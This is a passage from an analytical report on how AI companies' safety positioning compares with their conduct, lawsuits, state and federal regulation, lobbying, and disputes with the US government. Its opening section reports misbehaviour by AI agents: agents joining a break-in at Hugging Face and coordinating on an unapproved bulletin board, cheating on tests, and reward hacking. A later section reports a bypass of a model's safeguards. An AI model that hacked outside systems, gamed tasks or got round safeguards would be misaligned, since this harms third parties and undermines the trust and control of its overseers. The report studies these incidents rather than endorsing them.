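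Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in counts as one, but Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, so the disclosure did not depend only on OpenAI's willingness to report it. A company whose agents do more work will also have more incidents at the same failure rate, and neither company has published how many hours its agents worked.

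Users have reported far more misbehaviour than the companies have. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports gathered from public posts about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 121 of them severe and nearly four-fifths negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, but even if many are mistaken, they suggest that official disclosures cover a small part of what goes wrong. The counts don't show which company's agents are worse, partly because people complain most about the tools they use most.

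### How far positioning predicts conduct

With so few companies, positioning can only be a weak predictor. Only two of the eight companies classified at the start are safety-first, and one of them, Safe Superintelligence, has no product to test, which leaves Anthropic. If positioning made no difference and five companies finished a rating in random order, Anthropic would still come first one time in five. It came first in SaferAI's rating and level with OpenAI in the AI Safety Index, but the two ratings cover many of the same documents, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

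xAI is a useful counterexample for anyone who expects warnings to produce careful products. Musk has spoken about the dangers of AI for longer than almost any other executive, and his company's agent was among the worst at cheating. OpenAI is a counterexample in the other direction, because the company with the largest consumer product made the agent that cheated least.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that it is responsible for some of OpenAI's good results. Amodei writes that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate to show that they fit in at Anthropic. If Amodei is right, a safety-first company could improve the whole industry while making itself look less exceptional, and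 a comparison between companies would miss its main achievement. But researchers also move between developers and read one another's work, so OpenAI might well have made the same improvements without Anthropic's influence.

The timing of the companies' decisions fits their positioning somewhat better than their test results do. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay, while OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face break-in and after GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests. The only evidence for this difference is a handful of decisions and Anthropic's own account of its reasons. By November, Anthropic had also disclosed incidents involving its own models and had several months to watch what happened to OpenAI.

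## Lawsuits and consumer-protection law

A company with a billion users will probably attract more lawsuits than one that sells mainly to businesses, even if their models are equally safe. At least ten American states and dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, while Anthropic does not appear to face any comparable suit. The states mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving people about safety, so they are using some of its own safety-first statements against it. Their claims are still allegations, but a jury has accepted a similar one against Meta.

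### Why mass use leads to lawsuits

If a chatbot contributed to the death of one user in ten million each year, that would mean three deaths a year for a company with 30 million users and 120 for a company with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion. Each person who died may have a family who can sue, and the family may find the whole conversation saved on a phone, which is much stronger evidence than most injured consumers have. Some users are children, whom a jury is unlikely to blame for trusting a product.

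Plaintiffs can sue AI companies under existing laws. "No law has an AI exemption," the privacy group EPIC writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. State consumer-protection laws prohibit misleading claims about products. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, and under strict liability the victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

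Social media companies have often avoided liability through Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what other people post. That defence fits ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI is more likely to argue that the First Amendment protects the replies as speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the suit Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI, and allowed the case to continue (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

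### The families' cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test helps their case, since few parents would expect a homework assistant to discuss suicide with their child for months. In its reply, OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use.

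Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine's case and that of Allan Brooks, the Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced he had made world-saving discoveries. One court now handles trial preparation, but each plaintiff must still prove their own case.

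The plaintiffs discussed eight of the cases in their motion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and that only two of the eight involve minors. Protections for teenagers would therefore not have helped most of these users.

Causation is probably the hardest thing for the families to prove. OpenAI can argue that someone who died was already in crisis, and studies of chatbot users can't show what would have happened to one person without ChatGPT. A newer case seems intended to meet this objection. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The group says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, and that ChatGPT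 persuaded him over three months that life was suffering. No court has yet tested this account from his lawyers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against people who weren't using it. A widow says it helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. In a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These cases are even harder for plaintiffs, because the gunman's own decision comes between the chatbot and the injury.

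Even a company that wins a lawsuit may spend a lot defending it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that plaintiffs can demand records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial. In OpenAI's case, those records could include the A/B test results that favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

### The eight state suits

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits therefore do not represent eight independent investigations. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*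 (2026).

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite assurances to parents and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also describe a façade of safety that includes OpenAI's non-profit status and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can win by showing that a statement was likely to mislead consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

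The states allege that ChatGPT was dangerous because it coached people to kill themselves or others, encouraged paranoia and gave dangerous medical advice. They also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

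The states say OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter people and imitate human emotion so that users would depend on it and keep coming back. The GPT-4o update supports part of this claim, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone at the company wanted users to become dependent.

In a separate claim, the states allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action over similar conduct the day before. OpenAI faces a conflict between protecting privacy and identifying children, because checking people's ages more reliably usually means collecting more information about them.

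The suits also go well beyond consumer harm. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Idaho refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and they also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This would be an extraordinary order for a state court under a consumer-protection law. Hugging Face was not a consumer whom OpenAI had misled about a chatbot, and researchers have no agreed test a judge could use to decide whether a model is aligned.

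OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It also says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July break-in. The company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That request is reasonable if competitors' products carry the same risks, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were false.

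### Florida's suit and the Meta model

Florida had sued on 1 June, before any other state, and named Sam Altman as a defendant alongside the company. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports ten claims, including negligence and strict liability as well as deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly "by representing a dedication to safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission", a claim that once distinguished it from ordinary technology companies.

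Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. The state says ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida. If the court found 20,000 such users and counted each as one violation, the maximum would be $200 million, or 2% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum would be far larger if the court counted every conversation as a violation.

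Texas filed its own suit later in October, also naming Altman, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. Many more states may follow, since 42 are investigating OpenAI in an inquiry led by New York. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, New York has subpoenaed documents about advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, and how the company treats minors and older people.

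The states are following the approach that worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children. The state's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, which implies at least 75,000 violations. In August 2026, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. The same month, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media and agreed to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Fortune puts the settlement at $18 billion, while the Kansas Attorney General's *News Releases* give $17.1 billion.

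An $18 billion settlement would equal more than five months of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI is still losing money. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and they had years of internal research about teenagers. A settlement is also not an admission that the allegations were true. The New Mexico verdict is better evidence of how a jury might view false assurances to parents.

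| Case | Main claims | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Families against OpenAI, California (from August 2025) | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | Before trial |
| Florida against OpenAI (June 2026) | Deception, negligence, strict liability, nuisance | Allegations |
| Eight states against OpenAI (October 2026) | Deception, children's data | Allegations |
| New Mexico against Meta | Deception about child safety | Jury verdict and court order, $942 million |
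| Multistate litigation against Meta (from 2023) | Addictive design, harm to children | Settlement, August 2026 |

### Rules written for chatbots

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the companies that run them to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it applies mainly to consumer products.

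In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and they don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever the company says about its purpose. These companies must assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, and they face fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the European Commission began assessing whether the stricter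 duties should apply.

The Grok scandal showed how quickly regulators can react to a visible harm. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared on X. California and Arizona opened investigations in January, and Arizona's attorney general invited victims to come forward in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that 35 attorneys general demanded stronger action from xAI on 23 January. British and European regulators also opened investigations. xAI restricted the editing of photographs of real people within weeks of the first complaints.

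Most of the victims were people whose pictures someone else had uploaded to Grok, not users of the product themselves. The harm was not catastrophic either, and xAI's safety framework did not cover it.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the largest change. Setzer's mother sued in October 2024, and other families followed. A year after her suit, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The ban removed a core feature for many of its users, which a company focused only on usage would have been unlikely to do. Kentucky still sued Character.AI in January 2026, since a new safeguard doesn't cancel liability for earlier harm.

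OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. It later began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversations. The timing suggests that legal pressure mattered, though journalists and clinicians were also asking for similar changes. Fortune notes that the incidents in the October suits may all predate the August launch. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media found that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended.

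Lawsuits can therefore give companies a reason to address some of the harms that engagement figures miss. One death makes no visible difference to the number of daily users, but a lawsuit over it can cost a company millions of dollars and lead to years of demands for documents. Companies have the strongest legal reason to protect children, because those cases are the most likely to move a jury, while an adult who slowly becomes delusional may get less attention. Someone worried about a pandemic that has not happened has no injury to sue over, so a company that based its safety priorities on legal risk would probably do too little about catastrophic risk.

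Legal exposure can also discourage research. If a company studies how many of its users are in distress, the results may later show that it knew about a danger. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints draw on warnings from whistleblowers and internal watchdogs. OpenAI published its estimates of distressed users in October 2025, after the first suit, and a plaintiff could now use them to argue that it understood the scale of the problem. Avoiding such research is also risky, because laws such as Florida's cover what a company should have known.

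### Whether safety claims raise liability

A false safety claim can increase a company's liability, depending on how specific it is. Courts usually treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on, and "We care deeply about safety" is close to that. "Our app is suitable for 13-year-olds" is much closer to a statement of fact, and a parent might well act on it. Florida's claim about OpenAI's mission statement is therefore one of its weaker ones, unless the state can connect the mission to more specific assurances about ChatGPT.

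A company that never mentioned safety could still lose lawsuits over deception or defective products, so its positioning affects only part of its legal risk. Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about dangers it knew of, and an omission can be deceptive. The Raines' claim that ChatGPT was defective does not depend on any promise.

Before suing OpenAI, the Kansas Attorney General warned AI companies in writing that they might face liability if they had "misrepresented or exaggerated the safety" of their products, and gave them until 30 January 2026 to respond. A company can reduce that risk by making its products safer or, more cheaply, by making fewer or vaguer promises. A lawyer might recommend fewer or vaguer promises in a frontier safety framework too. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and a regulator could try the same argument if a company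 broke a promise to test a model.

But the possibility of a lawsuit makes a specific promise more believable, because a company that promises a particular test and skips it could be sued. Fear of liability may leave the public with fewer but more reliable safety promises, which could be an improvement for buyers who can't inspect a model themselves.

### Why Anthropic faces fewer suits

Anthropic has made more safety claims than any other large developer, but the states have sued OpenAI. Anthropic did receive a warning in August 2025, when 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists Anthropic among the recipients. The worst example in the letter came from Meta's internal rules, and receiving the letter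 did not mean that Anthropic had done anything similar.

The number of users explains some of the difference. Emarketer forecasts that Claude will reach about a seventh as many American internet users as ChatGPT in 2026. If OpenAI faced 40 private suits and suits were proportional to users, Anthropic would expect about six and have only a 0.3% chance of facing none. By the same calculation, a company with a fortieth of ChatGPT's users would expect one suit and have about a 37% chance of facing none. The estimate for Anthropic is rough because many of the cases concern conversations in 2024 and 2025, when Claude had fewer users.

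The way people use Claude probably matters as well. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s on Claude.ai, and it says most individuals use the product for work. Its business customers sign contracts, which often limit how much a supplier has to pay when something goes wrong. Anthropic's own tests in 2025 found that its models sometimes encouraged delusional beliefs too, so Claude isn't necessarily safer in the kinds of conversations that led to these suits.

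Selling to businesses hasn't kept Anthropic entirely out of court. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Since its share sale in November 2026, it has also had public shareholders, who can sue over losses caused by misleading statements, including those about safety. If Claude becomes popular for personal conversations, Anthropic will also face more of the legal risks that OpenAI faces, and plaintiffs could quote its many detailed safety promises against it.

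## Frontier-safety law, lobbying and conflict with government

Laws on catastrophic AI risk apply to companies based on their revenue and the computing power they use, so Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have much the same duties whatever they tell the public. Anthropic has still had far more trouble with the American government than its rivals have. One of its two largest disputes began with a contract term and the other with a model's hacking ability. Its political reputation probably made the contract dispute worse.

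### Which companies the laws cover

Legislators can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they use the amount of computation used to train it as a rough guide. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A good AI chip rents for about $2 an hour and performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly $140 million, which is more than universities and most start-ups can afford.

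Every developer above that threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine, since Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $1 million every eight minutes.

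New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register under the New York law and will have 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

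The European Union's rules also cover models below California's threshold. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI if its third-quarter revenue were sustained for a year.

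| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
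| EU rules for general-purpose models | Models over 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

A company can't escape these duties by not talking about catastrophic risks. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which would have been the simplest way to show that it complies with the underlying law, but it must still obey that law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The laws also do little for users of consumer chatbots, because SB 53's test, much like the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is whether a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

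A company's positioning matters under one part of SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that often describes its safeguards gives the state more statements to check.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make these commitments binding.

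Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly, saying that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the government has since told the companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for their controls due a month later. Outside auditors would be a real change for companies that have mostly judged themselves, but how much the auditors find will depend on their access and on standards that nobody has yet published.

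Mark Zuckerberg objects to talk of doom and Dario Amodei is known for it, but both accepted the same commitments in the accord. It is therefore poor evidence that a safety-first company submits to more oversight than a consumer-first one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised Anthropic for saying after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". In Mowshowitz's (2026) *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replies to Calvin's list of complaints and admits that some of the examples were mistakes.

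### The Pentagon dispute

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, was using Claude before the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events that followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

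The next day Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said the company supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

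Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered customers only where they used Claude directly in contracts with the department. The practical effect may be wider, because contractors may not want to use Claude in only part of their business. After the government won on appeal in September, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

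The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law. Nolan reports that the court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, even without a bad motive, might manipulate a product so that it stopped working for the government. Anthropic said it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't simply keep using an old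 one.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing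 to reverse such rulings. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

### Why the Pentagon acted

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation is protected speech, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. According to the court, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. The timing supports this, since the department had bought Claude even though Anthropic had been warning about AI since 2021, and the relationship collapsed within days of the refusal.

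The refusal doesn't explain everything the government did. If the problem was that Claude might fail during a military operation, the Pentagon could have stopped using it and hired another company. Trump's order covered every agency, including many that have no weapons, and he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he announced it. Retaliation, which the district court found, explains that order much better than a disagreement about contract wording does.

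Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law to enforce the limits. The difference in wording may have mattered to the department, officials may have been more generous to a company they liked better, or both.

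The department also worried about how much it depended on Claude. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its guardrails, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The concern about control applies to any developer whose model the military relies on, including one that has never warned of catastrophic risks.

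The contract terms started the dispute, and political hostility probably broadened the punishment. Neither disputed term is mainly about human extinction. A consumer-first company could refuse to help with mass surveillance because its users would hate it, and could then receive the same label under the majority's reading of the law.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, shortly after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order. Thompson quotes the company's statement that the order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone.

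The government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon researchers found it and took it to the White House. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so analysts disagreed about whether Amazon reported the problem out of alarm or because it saw an advantage in doing so.

Anthropic said the demonstration revealed only a few minor, known security flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use the same models to repair their own software, so a shutdown hurts defenders as well as attackers. He also complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government reached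 its decision.

The controls did not last, but by October Anthropic was listing their return as a risk to investors. In November it released a successor, Fable 5.2. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, had predicted a quick settlement and then another dispute six weeks later. He was more worried that OpenAI and others would hesitate to release their next models if a single letter could cost them billions.

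The models' capability best explains this order. The order named only two of Anthropic's models, and it followed a demonstration by an outside company. Thompson thinks such a conflict was bound to come as models improved, even if Mythos was not yet powerful enough to justify it. But if Anthropic is right that rivals' models could do the same thing, capability alone doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

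Officials may have issued the order partly because they believed Anthropic's warnings. In April the company had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. Someone then got past the safeguards on Fable, a model built from Mythos, which gave any official who had taken the warning seriously good reason to worry. Anthropic's defenders had to argue that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and Semafor thought the company might lose the moral high ground as a result. Hegseth celebrated the order, but there is little evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused it.

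Anthropic was not necessarily inconsistent in resisting, since a company can want rules with published criteria and still object to a letter that doesn't explain the government's concern. But its position would have been easier to defend if it had taken the bypass more seriously at the start. Semafor reports that the company had brushed off the White House's worries.

### What Anthropic told investors

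In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possibilities it described included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions against its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said regulators might enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals. It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

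Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that warnings like these are partly routine. They are more informative than most, however, because Anthropic had already lost government business and, for a time, its newest product. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the Pentagon dispute might do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that some customers might demand extra protection in their contracts.

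The company told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Its safety-first positioning is therefore a continuing disadvantage, though perhaps one with some benefit, since Semafor judged that most of the company's fights with the White House had helped it recruit engineers.

Anthropic's opponents can also use its own words against it. After its models hacked outside organisations during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that explanation. Calvin included the letter in his list of complaints. A company that had never claimed special expertise in alignment might have drawn much less criticism for the same mistake.

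### Lobbying positions and political money

Developers have disagreed more about which government should regulate AI, and how strictly, than about whether to regulate it. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than California passed. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. Meta has campaigned against separate state laws, which it says would slow American companies down. Anthropic also supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting them.

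All three positions have a commercial side. A single national rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones, especially if it requires little. Chip controls may reduce the risk of a hostile government building dangerous AI, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The company does give up some sales for related reasons by refusing to serve businesses based in China.

Political spending was more lopsided. The table's figures are from early in the 2026 election campaign, and the final totals may be much higher.

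| Donors | Committee | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, February 2026 | Elect supporters of AI safeguards |
| Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Light national rules in place of state laws |
| Meta | Several committees of its own | $65 million planned for 2026 | Elect state politicians friendly to AI companies |

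On these figures, the opponents of strict state laws had more than nine times the amount Anthropic had given. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual, so his donations aren't proof of OpenAI's policy. He and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. That donation may have helped relations with the White House, but nobody has shown that it affected any decision about OpenAI.

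Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, though much of Meta's lobbying concerned social media and other subjects. Money alone probably does not decide AI law, since California and New York still passed their laws.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress. The bill surprised people who expected the safety-first company to ask for the strictest rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack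 or a model escaping its developer's control.

California uses almost the same numbers to define the risks that a developer must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft makes them a condition for stopping a model. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the opinions of the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

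Independent evaluators would examine developers and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose which agencies rated the risky securities they sold.

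The draft bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI but leave child-safety laws in place. It would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", thinks it could make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is today.

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. An earlier version of their proposal would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group thought even that bill too weak. The FRONTIER Act includes licensing and standards for evaluators, which Anthropic's draft lacks, but Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, models that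 escape containment, and automated AI research.

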